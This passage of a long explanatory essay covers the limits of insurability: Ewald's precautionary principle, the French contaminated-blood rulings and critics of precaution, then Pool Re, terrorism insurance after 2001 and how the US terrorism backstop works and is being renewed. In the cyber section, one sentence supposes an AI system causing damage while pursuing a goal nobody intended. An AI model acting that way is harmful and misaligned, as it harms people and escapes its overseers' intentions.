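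Industrial work strained this arrangement. Suppose a mine with 2,000 workers loses about four of them in accidents every year. Someone has usually made a mistake, and under the older rule a court would look for it. Yet the number of deaths stays much the same as workers come and go, so they are in effect a predictable result of mining. A French law of 1898 made employers pay for accidents at work whatever the cause, including a worker's own carelessness, so courts no longer had to determine who had caused an accident before awarding compensation.

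Social security applied the same reasoning to illness and old age. In his preface to Godard's volume, Marceau Long, a former head of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, counted about forty special compensation schemes that French law had created since the change of 1898. They covered victims of road accidents, compulsory vaccination, nuclear accidents and terrorism, among others.

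Solidarity also involved prevention, by which Ewald means reducing risks that experts can measure. He traces the idea to Louis Pasteur's discoveries about infection and to the associations that engineers formed to make machines safer. People can only prevent dangers they know about, so prevention relied on confidence that science could master the effects of the technology it made possible.

### The contaminated-blood affair

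According to Ewald, medical accidents, global environmental damage and defective products undermined that confidence in the 1980s. Godard similarly wrote in 1998 that a series of accidents, some of which became public scandals, had contradicted earlier promises of control.

In France the worst of these scandals concerned blood. In the mid-1980s, haemophiliacs received clotting products contaminated with HIV, although heating the products could inactivate the virus. Long presided over the Conseil d'État when it ruled on the state's liability in 1993. The legal adviser who presented the case argued that it was unrealistic to require officials to act only on scientific certainty. The adviser described two stages between ignorance and certainty: first clues accumulate, and then practical evidence confirms a hypothesis that scientists cannot yet fully explain. Knowledge of HIV transmission and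 of heat treatment had reached the second stage by October 1984. The court agreed, and Long described its reasoning as a small step from existing law. In this reasoning, prudence became precaution when lives were at stake, and from a certain moment officials were at fault if they failed to take precautions.

In May 1995 the court decided three cases about blood products too fragile to heat. A second adviser considered whether the transfusion centres had been at fault, using four ministerial circulars issued between 1983 and 1990 as a rough record of what doctors had known at each date. The adviser wanted to distinguish negligence from the inevitable delay when people face a new threat. The court held the centres liable without fault because of the risks involved in supplying blood, so it did not need this distinction.

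Ewald knew these disputes first-hand. Bernard Kouchner, the health minister, had asked him to study medical accidents, and Ewald reported in October 1992. When the 1997 essay appeared, he was director of public affairs at the Fédération française des sociétés d'assurances, the French insurers' trade association. He later became professor of insurance at the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers and director of the École nationale d'assurances, according to the biographical entry *Ewald, François (1946-)*.

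Ewald was the insurers' public affairs director, and insurers had a large stake in how far courts extended liability for dangers that nobody had understood at the time. His argument that some harms are beyond risk calculation therefore calls for some caution, as did the nuclear companies' testimony in the 1950s. But he was interpreting legal history, and readers can check his interpretation against the rulings.

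### Irreparable harm and the demon

Precaution applies where damage could be serious and irreversible and where science cannot settle whether it will happen. Ewald treats the two conditions separately.

Under solidarity, people could impose risks on others if they were prepared to pay for the consequences. A mine owner could run a dangerous mine and compensate the injured because every loss had a price. This arrangement fails when damage is irreparable, because the victims would not regard a payment as making good what they had lost, and some could never receive one. Kashiwaba thinks Ewald had in mind the environment itself and future generations, whom French law mentions. This is the compensation limit, which Ewald reached by asking what could satisfy a victim rather than what an insurer could afford.

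The uncertainty also differs from that of an ordinary accident. An insurer doesn't know which miner will be hurt but can estimate how many. Under precaution, people may doubt whether an activity causes the damage, and even whether there is any damage. Deprins (2008), in *Du probable à l'angoisse*, quotes the essay's definition of the uncertain as what one can dread without being able to evaluate. Deprins also draws attention to Ewald's remarks on the delay between cause and effect. In an accident, the two occur close together, but pollution may show its effects only after decades, when it is too late to do anything about the cause.

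Ewald's demon comes from René Descartes, who supposed in the *Meditations* (1641) that a powerful and malicious demon was deceiving him about everything, and asked what he could still know. Ewald applies the supposition to action. Arnoldussen, in *Precautionary Logic and a Policy of Moderation*, quotes the central passage, in which one must act as if the demon could have "slipped into the folds of an apparently innocent enterprise". On this view, a manufacturer that has dealt with all the known hazards of a product must also ask what it doesn't know about the product, imagine the worst, and treat that possibility as a reason to act.

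This duty to suspect changes what counts as fault. Under the older law, people could usually defend themselves by showing that nobody could have known of the danger. In another chapter of the 1997 volume, the lawyer Gilles Martin wrote that courts might find fault with people who took no precautions when in doubt, as well as those who neglected a known risk.

Descartes could doubt everything because he had put practical decisions aside while he thought, and he believed he had recovered certainty by the end. A health minister can't put decisions aside or recover certainty. Scientists can help, but their role has changed. Under solidarity, governments asked them how large a risk was. In the new paradigm, Ewald writes, science is "consulted less for the knowledge it offers than for the doubt it insinuates". More research doesn't necessarily reassure anyone, since a study that answers one question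 may raise several others.

Ewald had reservations about this way of thinking. The demon requires decision-makers to consider the worst case, while the legal versions of the principle ask for measures that are scientifically grounded and economically acceptable. But scientists cannot vouch for what they have not yet discovered, and some of the things at stake have no price. Kashiwaba finds this tension throughout the essay. Ewald tried to resolve it through sustainable development, which aims to keep economic growth while reducing the damage it may do.

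### Who decides under uncertainty

Ewald concluded that precaution makes decisions political when the evidence cannot settle whether to act. In a 1992 essay he had already described environmental policy as a space for democratic debate, in which experts supply the terms of the argument but do not dictate the result. Deprins credits him with changing Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" to "I decide, therefore I am." The philosopher Catherine Larrère also saw precaution as transferring decisions from scientists to politicians, with more room for public participation.

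The transfer gives governments more freedom than this democratic language suggests. A minister who may act without proof can protect the public sooner, but critics will find it harder to show that the action was unjustified. In the blood affair, moreover, judges had the final say on what officials should have suspected in 1984, and they ruled years later, when the outcome was known. The four circulars were an attempt to correct for this hindsight by establishing what people had known at each date. Under precaution, a decision-maker therefore answers to voters at the time and possibly to a court afterwards, and may restrict an activity mainly to avoid blame.

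### What precaution replaces

People often read Ewald as arguing that precaution replaces insurance, and his 1997 essay partly supports this reading. In Kashiwaba's summary, Ewald ends the essay by concluding that precaution leads out of the age of the insurance society, because risk and insurance can no longer serve as a model for describing the world. But the abstract of the 2002 version says the new paradigm "will undoubtedly remain a paradigm of insurance", though in a new form. Kashiwaba believes the two texts overlap but are separate papers, so Ewald may have changed his mind. The two statements are also compatible if the first is about a general picture of the world and the second is about institutions that pay for losses.

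Ewald uses the word insurance broadly in his abstract. He calls responsibility a paradigm of insurance because it assumes that someone can compensate a loss, and solidarity one because it relies on compulsory pools. Under precaution, the language of risk is no longer enough to describe every kind of insecurity. A company can also no longer assume that being willing to pay for damage entitles it to go ahead. Victims still need money, and nothing in his argument implies that they should stop receiving it.

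French law in those years supports this. In 1993 the Conseil d'État found the state at fault for not acting on its doubts about blood products that could have been heat-treated. In 1995 it extended compensation without fault to people infected by products that could not be heat-treated. In Ewald's terms, the judges applied precaution and solidarity to the same disaster. The Barnier law of 1995 wrote the precautionary principle into French legislation. It also used insurance money to help prevent deaths, a harm that insurance could not repair. A levy on natural-disaster insurance premiums financed a new fund to buy out property where a natural hazard seriously threatened lives.

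Ewald never meant the paradigms as a strict sequence. Brunet and colleagues present it as a correction to him that all three coexist, with a different one dominant depending on the kind of uncertainty. But Ewald had already concluded in his 1997 essay that responsibility, solidarity and precaution were complementary attitudes to uncertainty.

Long was afraid that precaution might displace compensation by another route. If paying every victim regardless of fault became too expensive, courts might require fault again and widen it to include failures to take precautions. Victims would then have to prove such a failure, whereas under no-fault liability they need only prove what caused the harm. Long thought this unlikely in the Conseil d'État's case law but said it would be a step backwards.

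Ewald's argument applies to the pricing and compensation limits on insurability, but not to the capacity limit. A state can ease the capacity limit with a backstop, without adopting precaution.

In the later interview with Politique Internationale, Ewald set a narrower limit on what can be insured than he had in 1991. He said that practically everything can become a risk except events with too little data to calculate a probability. He took this limit from Knight, who had been less strict about it. Ewald saw a continuing conflict between people who think data can make every danger calculable and precautionary thinkers, who see reliance on such calculations as the greatest danger. He did not expect big data or artificial intelligence to end uncertainty.

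### From the Barnier law to the Constitution

The precautionary principle is older than Ewald's essay. Institut Sapiens' *Notre si cher principe de précaution* (2018) traces it to a German environmental bill of 1973. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the United Nations environment conference in 1992. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, but it sets no standard for how much to do.

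The Barnier law, named after environment minister Michel Barnier, followed in February 1995. It limited the principle to damage that was both serious and irreversible, and required measures to be effective, proportionate and available at an economically acceptable cost. Ten years later France gave the principle constitutional rank in Article 5 of its Environmental Charter, which requires public authorities to have the risks assessed and adopt provisional, proportionate measures to prevent environmental damage that is uncertain but could be serious and irreversible. The article does not mention cost, but it applies only to public authorities and only to environmental harm, so on its wording it would not have covered contaminated blood.

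All of these texts are milder than Ewald's image of the demon suggests. They provide for officials to investigate and to take limited measures that they can later revise, and none requires proof that an activity is harmless. Institut Sapiens, a French think tank hostile to the principle, accepts that its original philosophy favoured action over abstention, but argues that in France it has fostered an anti-scientific movement. The wording of the law can't settle that claim, because it is about political culture. A principle limited to proportionate measures may still encourage officials to forbid whatever they might later be blamed for allowing.

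### Sunstein, Dupuy and Godard

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Paralyzing principle*, argued that precaution gives no guidance because there are risks on all sides. Anyone who tried to apply it universally would be "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all". For example, a hospital that refused to use any blood that might carry an unknown virus would protect its patients from infection, but some of them would bleed to death. In Sunstein's view, people who think the principle points in a clear direction have looked at only some of the dangers.

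Arnoldussen makes the related criticism that advocates of precaution assume technology has made people more vulnerable, without comparing the new dangers with the natural ones it has reduced.

Defenders reply that Sunstein's objection defeats only the strong versions of the principle, and Sunstein largely agrees. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Precautions & nature*, he counted at least twenty incompatible definitions and said that no reasonable person could object to the weakest. His *Au-delà du principe de précaution* (2010) discusses the French Constitution alongside these weak versions, and proposes an alternative that weighs costs and benefits while paying special attention to irreversible and potentially catastrophic harm. *Reconstructing Precaution, Deconstructing Misconceptions* (2011) also attributes much of the dispute to the number of definitions and sets out a mild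 one. The reply works better for the French texts than for Ewald's demon, which is about as strong a version as anyone has described. Defenders who make it also concede a good deal, since a version mild enough to avoid the objection leaves most of the decision to other considerations.

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher, thought that precaution misidentified the obstacle to preventing catastrophes. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002) and *Principe de précaution et catastrophisme éclairé* (2003), he argued that people often fail to act because they do not believe what they already know, so more knowledge would not help. His remedy was to treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future, to make it seem real enough that people would act. This is paradoxical, because successful prevention would show that the future was not fixed. Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005), in *Living with uncertainty*,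 proposed replacing the precautionary principle with a continuing assessment in which people anticipate how others will later judge the morality of their present choices.

The blood affair partly supports Dupuy. By the court's dating, officials had sufficient evidence by October 1984, and their later failures were not due to a lack of information. But disbelief and uncertainty are hard to separate in practice. Someone who does not want to believe a warning can nearly always find a gap in the evidence, and even the mildest version of precaution removes that excuse. Dupuy's approach is also less helpful where specialists disagree about whether a danger exists, because there is no common knowledge to disbelieve.

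Godard accepted precaution but rejected the focus on the worst case. In *L'ambivalence de la précaution*, he observed that people can now connect almost any natural event to human responsibility, at least indirectly, so suspicion can arise on any occasion. A duty to act on every suspicion would have no end. In his contribution to Godard and Lagadec (2003), he contrasted an "apocalyptic" approach with a proportionate one and examined the ideas of Hans Jonas, the German philosopher who wanted fear of the worst to guide decisions about technology.

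Godard and colleagues had criticised Jonas on two grounds in a 2002 book, and Kashiwaba argues that both apply to Ewald's demon. The first is that searching for the worst case leads to a demand for zero risk, which would restrict every suspect activity, including those needed to deal with existing environmental damage. The second is that the rule fails when more than one option could lead to the worst outcome. A surgical patient who needs blood could die with the transfusion or without it, so considering only the worst outcome gives no basis for choosing, even if death is almost certain without the blood and very unlikely with it.

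Ewald moved towards this position. The 1997 essay treated Jonas favourably, but in *Le principe de précaution* (2001), a short book with the economist Christian Gollier and the lawyer Nicolas de Sadeleer, Ewald separated the principle from Jonas, arguing that the principle supports sustainable development and retains some trust in science. Kashiwaba traces the earlier essay's ambivalence to two conceptions of precaution that Ewald probably had not distinguished. The Rio version uses risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, while the version that Greenpeace favours involves distrust of risk assessment and tends to require zero risk.

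Precaution is hard to make proportionate because the principle applies where nobody can calculate the probability of the harm, and perhaps not its size either. Officials can still compare how plausible the competing hypotheses are, start with measures that they can reverse, and pay for research that may justify tightening or lifting them. The Charter's provisional measures and risk assessments fit this approach. But officials rely mainly on scientists to judge plausibility, so proportionate precaution returns to experts some of the authority that Ewald thought had passed to politics.

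## Terrorism insurance after 11 September 2001

Terrorism is hard to insure because attackers choose their targets and change their methods. When insurers stopped covering it, Britain and the United States treated the gap mainly as a shortage of private money and provided a backstop. Britain did so first, in 1993.

### Pool Re

On 10 April 1992 the Provisional IRA exploded a bomb outside the Baltic Exchange in London's financial district, killing three people and doing several hundred million pounds of damage. Ordinary commercial policies covered terrorism, and insurers recovered much of the cost from reinsurers. That autumn the reinsurers announced that they would exclude terrorism in Britain from January 1993. Insurers warned customers that they would have to do the same, and in December the government agreed to act as reinsurer of last resort.

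Insurers then set up Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer for terrorism damage to commercial property. A business that wants the cover pays its insurer an extra premium. The insurer bears the first part of any loss and passes the rest of the risk, with the premium, to Pool Re. If claims exhaust Pool Re's funds, the Treasury pays and Pool Re repays it from later premiums. Businesses must insure all their properties in Great Britain or none, which prevents them from covering only the offices most likely to be attacked. Pool Re pays for the Treasury's guarantee and has never had to use it, despite large claims from a second City bomb in April 1993 and one in Manchester in 1996.

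Pool Re does not operate in Northern Ireland, where attacks were far more frequent. There the state compensated property owners directly from public funds.

### The losses of 2001 and who paid them

Before 11 September 2001, American commercial policies generally did not exclude terrorism. The attacks that day therefore led to claims under many kinds of policy at once, covering buildings, lost business income, aircraft, lives and workers' compensation, which pays for injuries and deaths at work. The *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), from the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office, puts the insured losses at about $59 billion in 2024 prices, or roughly $33 billion in 2001 prices. Reinsurers reimbursed about two-thirds of this.

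Insurers paid most of these claims. Many policies excluded acts of war, and politicians were already calling the attacks that, but leading insurers announced within days that they would not rely on the exclusion. The largest dispute was over how much insurers owed. Larry Silverstein, who had leased the Trade Center weeks earlier, had about $3.5 billion of cover for each "occurrence" and argued that two aircraft made two occurrences. Juries reached different answers for different insurers because the policy wordings differed, and the last insurers settled in 2007, bringing the total payout to about $4.6 billion. Most insurers survived their losses, but Taisei Fire and Marine, a Japanese company that had taken on too much aviation reinsurance, failed.

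Congress dealt with liability before insurance. Eleven days after the attacks, a new law capped the airlines' liability at the amount of their liability insurance. It also created a public fund for the injured and the families of the dead, which eventually paid about $7 billion. In return, claimants gave up most of their rights to sue.

### How cover disappeared

Airlines lost cover first. Their insurers gave seven days' notice that they would cut liability cover for war and terrorism to $50 million, and governments provided guarantees to keep aircraft flying.

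Reinsurers had charged little or nothing for terrorism before the attacks, and most of their contracts came up for renewal on 1 January 2002. Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway owned the large reinsurer General Re, told shareholders that it had overlooked or dismissed the possibility of large terrorism losses when setting prices. After the attacks, insurers and reinsurers recognised that they lacked the data to model or price the risk reliably, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026). Terrorism met the pricing limit because past attacks were a poor guide to the next one, governments kept the best intelligence secret, and protecting one building might only send the attackers to another.

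Terrorism cover also ran into the capacity limit, since one attack could produce losses on many kinds of policy at once and push down the value of insurers' investments. But the industry as a whole was not short of money. Within months, investors had put billions of dollars into new reinsurers in Bermuda, attracted by higher prices for other catastrophe cover. They were willing to back hurricane cover but committed very little capital to terrorism, which suggests that the two limits reinforced each other. Investors commit less capital when they cannot estimate how often they will lose it or how many of their contracts one attack would affect.

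State regulators do not approve the wording of reinsurance contracts, so reinsurers could exclude terrorism immediately. Ordinary insurers needed permission, and from January 2002 they faced carrying the risk without reinsurance. In December 2001 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators, backed a standard exclusion. By the end of February 2002 regulators in 45 states had approved it, but those in California and New York had not. The exclusion applied to attacks that caused more than $25 million of insured losses across the industry, or that killed or seriously injured at least 50 people. Insurers could exclude nuclear, chemical and biological attacks of any size. They could not exclude terrorism from workers' compensation in any state, and NAIC still puts take-up in that line at effectively 100%.

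Some businesses could still buy cover, but at much higher prices. Howard Kunreuther and Erwann Michel-Kerjan gave the example of O'Hare airport in Chicago, which had $750 million of terrorism cover for $125,000 a year before the attacks. Afterwards insurers offered it only $150 million, for $6.9 million a year, a 276-fold rise in the price per dollar of cover. If the premiums had reflected expected losses alone, the old one would have implied a total loss once in 6,000 years and the new one a total loss once in about 22 years. Little evidence supported either figure, and the new premium also included a large charge for capital.

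Lenders usually require borrowers to insure the buildings they buy, so the shortage of terrorism cover also affected property finance. The credit-rating agency Moody's downgraded about $4.5 billion of securities backed by commercial mortgages in 2002 because the buildings were not insured against terrorism. A property industry group reported that more than $15 billion of projects had stalled, though it was campaigning for federal help at the time.

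### How the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act works

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. The Act voided the exclusions insurers had just introduced, although an insurer could restore one if the customer would not pay for the cover. Insurers must now offer terrorism cover in most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance, on terms that do not differ materially from the rest of the policy. The Act does not regulate the price of this cover, and customers may decline it.

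Federal money becomes available only if the Secretary of the Treasury, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, certifies an act of terrorism. Courts cannot review the decision. The act must be violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, and must cause damage in the United States or, in a few cases, abroad. Someone must have committed it to coerce the American public or influence the government. The Secretary cannot certify an act that causes $5 million or less in insurance losses or, except for workers' compensation, one that is part of a war declared by Congress.

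After certification, the Treasury pays only if insured losses across the industry exceed a trigger of $200 million in the calendar year. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines. The Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20%.

An insurer with $1 billion of relevant premiums and a $700 million loss has a deductible of $200 million. The Treasury pays 80% of the remaining $500 million, or $400 million, and the insurer pays the other $100 million, bringing its total cost to $300 million. Under the original terms for 2003, with a 7% deductible and a 90% federal share, the insurer would have paid $133 million.

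The trigger can leave a small insurer exposed. If an insurer with $100 million of premiums and a $20 million deductible lost $150 million, and no other insurer had losses, it would receive nothing because total losses would be below the trigger.

When insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, the Treasury stops paying, and so do insurers that have met their deductibles. Policyholders bear the rest, and the Treasury decides how to divide the available money. This cap limits what insurers owe their customers. Unlike the Price-Anderson Act's cap, it does not limit what an attacker or a negligent building owner owes a victim.

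The Treasury charges insurers nothing in advance but recovers money afterwards through a surcharge on all commercial policies in the covered lines, including those of customers who declined terrorism cover. If the losses insurers bear themselves fall short of a benchmark, the Treasury must recover 140% of the shortfall. For 2026 the benchmark is $58.7 billion or the total insured loss, whichever is smaller. The Treasury may also recover the rest of what it spent.

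The table applies these rules to four losses, using the $327 billion of relevant premiums that the Federal Insurance Office reports for 2025.

| Insured loss | Insurers affected | Insurers pay | Treasury pays | Treasury must recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $700 million | One, with $1 billion of premiums | $300 million | $400 million | $560 million |
| $59 billion | A quarter of the market | $24.9 billion | $34.1 billion | $47.3 billion |
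| $100 billion | A quarter of the market | $33.1 billion | $66.9 billion | $35.9 billion |
| $100 billion | The whole market, in proportion | $72.3 billion | $27.7 billion | Nothing |

After a loss the size of 11 September, the federal government would pay part of the affected insurers' losses and then collect 140% of that amount from commercial policyholders across the country. Taxpayers take on a large risk only when a loss is bigger and falls on few insurers. In the third case, the Treasury would be $31 billion short unless it used its discretion to collect more, and it could collect at most 3% of premiums a year that way, or just under $10 billion. The repayment rules probably explain why a budget estimate in the Congressional Record (2026) shows that extending the programme would reduce the federal deficit by more than $1 billion.

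The Treasury had not certified any act of terrorism by late 2026, so the scheme had never been tested by a real claim. It did not certify even the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, which killed three people and injured hundreds. It never announced a formal decision, which left businesses that had declined terrorism cover unsure whether their exclusions applied, because many exclusions depend on certification.

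### What the evidence shows

*Catastrophic Events, Parameter Uncertainty and the Breakdown of Implicit Long-Term Contracting* (David Cummins and Christopher Lewis, 2003) found that American insurers' shares fell after the attacks. Shares in financially strong insurers recovered after the first week, but shares in weaker ones did not. This was probably because investors expected customers to move to insurers that could survive another large loss, and to pay them more for cover.

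In *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance*, Jeffrey Brown and colleagues (2004) studied how share prices reacted to thirteen events that led to the Act's passage. They looked at the industries it was most likely to affect, including insurance, banking, construction and property. Most of the reactions were negative, and for property and liability insurers the Act was at best neutral. These insurers gained free reinsurance but could no longer refuse to cover terrorism. For the other industries, Brown and colleagues suggested that the Act might have displaced better private arrangements and reduced the chance of more generous federal aid after an attack.

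These results are only moderate evidence against the claim that the economy urgently needed the Act. Share prices respond to news that investors did not expect, and the bill moved through Congress over about a year in which many other things affected the market. The results also leave out private companies that could not get a mortgage on a new building, because those companies had no share price.

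Evidence on purchases is more favourable. The broker Marsh found that about 27% of its larger American clients bought terrorism cover for their property in 2003. The share rose to nearly 60% within a few years and has stayed near that level since. The Federal Insurance Office quotes another broker, Aon, as crediting the programme with an 80% fall in the price of terrorism cover for property. Small and medium-sized businesses often buy package policies, and about 78% of these, measured by premium, now include terrorism cover. The office also found that take-up across the market had recently declined somewhat, which it could not explain with the available data.

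The price of terrorism insurance probably fell for several reasons. The Treasury's free layer of cover reduced what insurers could lose, but insurers also built better models, rebuilt their capital and went years without another attack on that scale. There is no record of the American market without the programme over the same period, so how much each of these contributed is unknown. Insurers and brokers praise the programme, but they also benefit from it.

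The Federal Insurance Office estimates that insurers earned about $64.1 billion in premiums for terrorism cover from 2003 to 2025, excluding companies that insure only their owners. That averages $2.8 billion a year, enough to pay for a loss on the scale of 11 September roughly every 21 years. Insurers have had no certified losses over that period. Unlike Pool Re, they do not keep these premiums in a separate fund, so they have already spent much of the money on expenses, taxes and other claims or returned it to shareholders.

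#### Private reinsurance

Free federal cover must displace some private reinsurance, because few insurers would pay a reinsurer to cover losses that the Treasury will cover at no charge. It is harder to know whether reinsurers would have covered those losses if the Treasury had not.

Congress raised the programme's deductible from 7% of premiums to 20% and cut the federal share from 90% to 80%, and growing premiums raised the deductibles further in dollar terms. The Federal Insurance Office observed no market disruption from the 2015 changes. Private insurers and reinsurers could therefore carry more risk than the original terms required. But reinsurance for terrorism has grown more slowly than reinsurance for natural disasters, and state regulators doubt that insurers would consistently offer meaningful amounts of cover without a backstop. A mutual insurers' association warned that much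 higher deductibles would make terrorism a "bet the company" risk for all but the largest insurers.

Ending the programme might not save taxpayers money either. A 2014 study by Tom LaTourrette and Noreen Clancy of RAND, an American research organisation, concluded that for losses of up to about $50 billion the government would spend more without it, because fewer businesses would be insured and Congress would probably give disaster aid to the uninsured ones. This conclusion assumes Congress would be as generous as it had been after earlier disasters.

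#### Precautions against attack

Cheap cover gives businesses little financial reason to protect themselves. About 31% of insurers add no charge for terrorism when they include it in a wider policy. Where they do charge, terrorism makes up about 2.6% of the premium. A business that pays $100,000 for its policy would save only $1,300 if better security halved the terrorism charge, and that might be less than the cost of one camera. The surcharge after an attack also depends on the size of each customer's premium, regardless of whether its building is a likely target or a remote warehouse. Commercial policyholders have no equivalent of the American reactor owners' institute, which can put pressure on careless members.

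The programme may not be the main reason for these weak incentives. Even before 2001, American insurers mostly covered terrorism without a separate charge, and businesses have strong reasons besides insurance to protect their staff. In a 2005 paper, the economists Lakdawalla and Zanjani argued that when one owner fortifies a building, attackers may choose a less protected one instead. Owners do not count this harm to their neighbours, so they may spend more on protection than is best for society. Subsidised insurance could then correct this by weakening their incentive to spend. The argument does not apply to measures that make attacks less likely everywhere, such as reporting a suspicious purchase of chemicals.

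### Renewal in 2026 and cyber attacks

Congress created the programme for three years, as temporary help while private insurers rebuilt their capital and improved their models. Congress has since renewed it four times, in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. The 2015 renewal came twelve days after the programme lapsed. During earlier delays, some insurers issued policies with "springing exclusions", which would cancel terrorism cover partway through the year if the Act expired.

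The federal backstop's current authority ends on 31 December 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it to the end of 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The Senate passed its own seven-year extension by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The bills differed on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*), and the two chambers still had to agree on one text. Senators had also offered their version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to APPA, an association of publicly owned electric utilities.

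The House bill would keep the main financial terms. From 2029, it would double the minimum loss for certification to $10 million. The Treasury would normally have 90 days after announcing a review to decide whether to certify an act, but could take up to a year from the damage if it lacked information. Representative John Rose proposed larger changes in an amendment that would have cut the federal share to 70%, raised the trigger to $250 million and required a study of charging insurers an annual fee. The House Financial Services Committee rejected it by 49 votes to 2.

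Cyber attacks are the main point of disagreement over what the programme should cover. The Treasury confirmed in 2016 that the programme could apply to cyber insurance, but only for a certified act of terrorism. Most large cyber losses would be hard to certify. Criminals who lock a company's computers for ransom usually want money rather than political influence, a faulty software update has no attacker, and investigators may take months to identify who was responsible. Insurers may also exclude catastrophic cyber losses from their policies. Snape (2026) warned in *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop* that such exclusions could leave businesses exposed even with the federal programme in place.

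In a comment to the Treasury, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argued that the programme does not suit cyber risk and that private reinsurers cannot remove the limits on cyber insurance (FDD, 2026). It proposed a separate federal reinsurance scheme for cyber losses, whether or not terrorists caused them. The Federal Insurance Office has modelled insured losses from events such as a ransomware attack on a widely used operating system. It also asked insurers to estimate their property, injury and cyber losses from an attack on Ashburn, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres.

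The Act's definition of terrorism depends on who acted and why, so an attack that a person carried out using AI could meet it. The same damage probably would not qualify if an AI system caused it through a fault or while pursuing a goal nobody intended. The programme also excludes professional liability insurance, which many technology firms rely on when their services fail.

The federal government may pay little even after a certified attack if insurers have excluded the cause. Insurers can exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological losses where state law allows, because the law requires them only to offer terrorism cover on the same terms as the rest of the policy. If terrorists used AI to develop and release a pathogen, the Treasury would share the cost of workers' compensation claims, which insurers cannot exclude. Insurers would not pay for most other losses, so the Treasury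 would have no payments to share.

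## What scholars of risk made of the terrorism case

Ulrich Beck applied his theory of risk society to terrorism in 2002. He compared the attacks of 11 September with the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and argued that no private company would bear the cost of future catastrophes like them. Events at first seemed to support him. Insurers asked the federal government for help, and an official of the General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, testified that the industry had decided terrorism was "not an insurable risk at this time". But several scholars who then studied how insurers dealt with catastrophes concluded that Beck had separated insurable from uninsurable dangers too sharply.

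### Cover based on judgment

The sociologists Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, used interviews and documents to study how American insurers and the federal government responded to the 2001 attacks. They found that the insurance system had covered the losses reasonably well, despite some difficulties, and that industry and government had then rebuilt the market together, with government as the ultimate manager of the risk.

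Insurers could take part in this because they had never relied on data alone. According to Ericson and Doyle, an insurer may cover a risk, however uncertain the science is, if it expects an acceptable loss ratio (the share of premiums it pays out in claims). Each company also has its own definition of a catastrophe. A $300 million loss would nearly destroy an insurer with $400 million of capital, but one with $20 billion could absorb it.

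*Uncertain Business*, by Doyle and Ericson (2004), extends the argument to early death, disability and earthquakes. In each field, data on the risk were missing, inadequate, contradictory or ignored, and insurers filled the gaps with intuition, moral judgment and speculation. In 1921, Knight had described much the same practice at Lloyd's.

A market that depends on judgment can change very quickly, as the price of O'Hare airport's terrorism cover did after the attacks. Ericson and Doyle thought that insurers add to uncertainty as well as protect people against it. They concluded that insurers' decisions about uncertain risks can bring windfall profits or ruinous losses, cause crises in the supply of insurance, and create new forms of inequality and exclusion.

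These findings refute part of Beck's claim. Insurers sell cover even where actuaries cannot calculate probabilities, which he had assumed was impossible. More than half of larger American businesses now buy terrorism cover, though he had treated terrorism as uninsurable. The evidence better supports his narrower claim that private companies would not carry the risk alone, since most businesses got access to terrorism cover only after the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 brought in federal support.

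Aradau and van Munster (2007), in *Governing terrorism through risk*, replied to Beck that federal help was only temporary, since the Act was written in the expectation that private insurers would take over. This was reasonable at the time, but Congress has kept renewing the programme.

Beck later accepted, in a 2009 book, that private insurers might cover catastrophes, but he expected the cover to be "selective" and "fragile", with repeated cycles of expansion, collapse and government rescue (Collier, Elliott and Lehtonen, 2021, *Climate change and insurance*). Ericson and Doyle had found something similar. But in their account an insurer's refusal depends on its finances and its judgment of the risk, so it does not show, as Beck thought it did, that a danger has escaped society's control.

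### Simulated disasters

Even an insurer that relies on judgment needs some estimate of what a disaster would cost. For house fires, it can use records of past losses. Collier (2008), in *Enacting catastrophe*, described a method for disasters that lack adequate records. In this method, which he called enactment, experts simulate the disaster and estimate the damage. Collier traced the method through civil defence, natural hazards and terrorism.

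In the late 1940s, American civil defence planners needed a way to estimate the damage from an atomic attack, because no enemy had dropped an atomic bomb on an American city. They could take a map showing where people lived and worked, choose a point for the explosion, draw rings around it for different levels of blast and heat, and add up the deaths and damage in each ring. This required a description of the event, an inventory of everything in its path, and an estimate of the harm that each level of force would do.

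In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers developed similar simulations for natural hazards. Insurers at the time often used simple rules, such as doubling the largest loss on record, according to *Cat Modeling*, an article in the magazine The Actuary. The computer models that replaced these rules usually have three parts. One generates possible events, another estimates the damage to each building, and the last calculates what insurers would owe under their policies.

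Gray's *Damage Functions* describes how a model sends thousands of artificial hurricanes towards a digital copy of the American coast, to produce a range of storms that would take thousands of years to observe. If an insurer's losses exceed $1 billion in 50 of 10,000 simulated years, it can treat a loss of that size as having a 0.5% chance each year, although its own records may cover only a few decades.

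Catastrophe modellers began modelling terrorism after 2001. The model built by RMS, a company that estimates catastrophe losses for insurers, came to include 30 types of attack, from conventional bombs to nuclear weapons. Collier examined proposals to use such risk assessments to distribute federal money.

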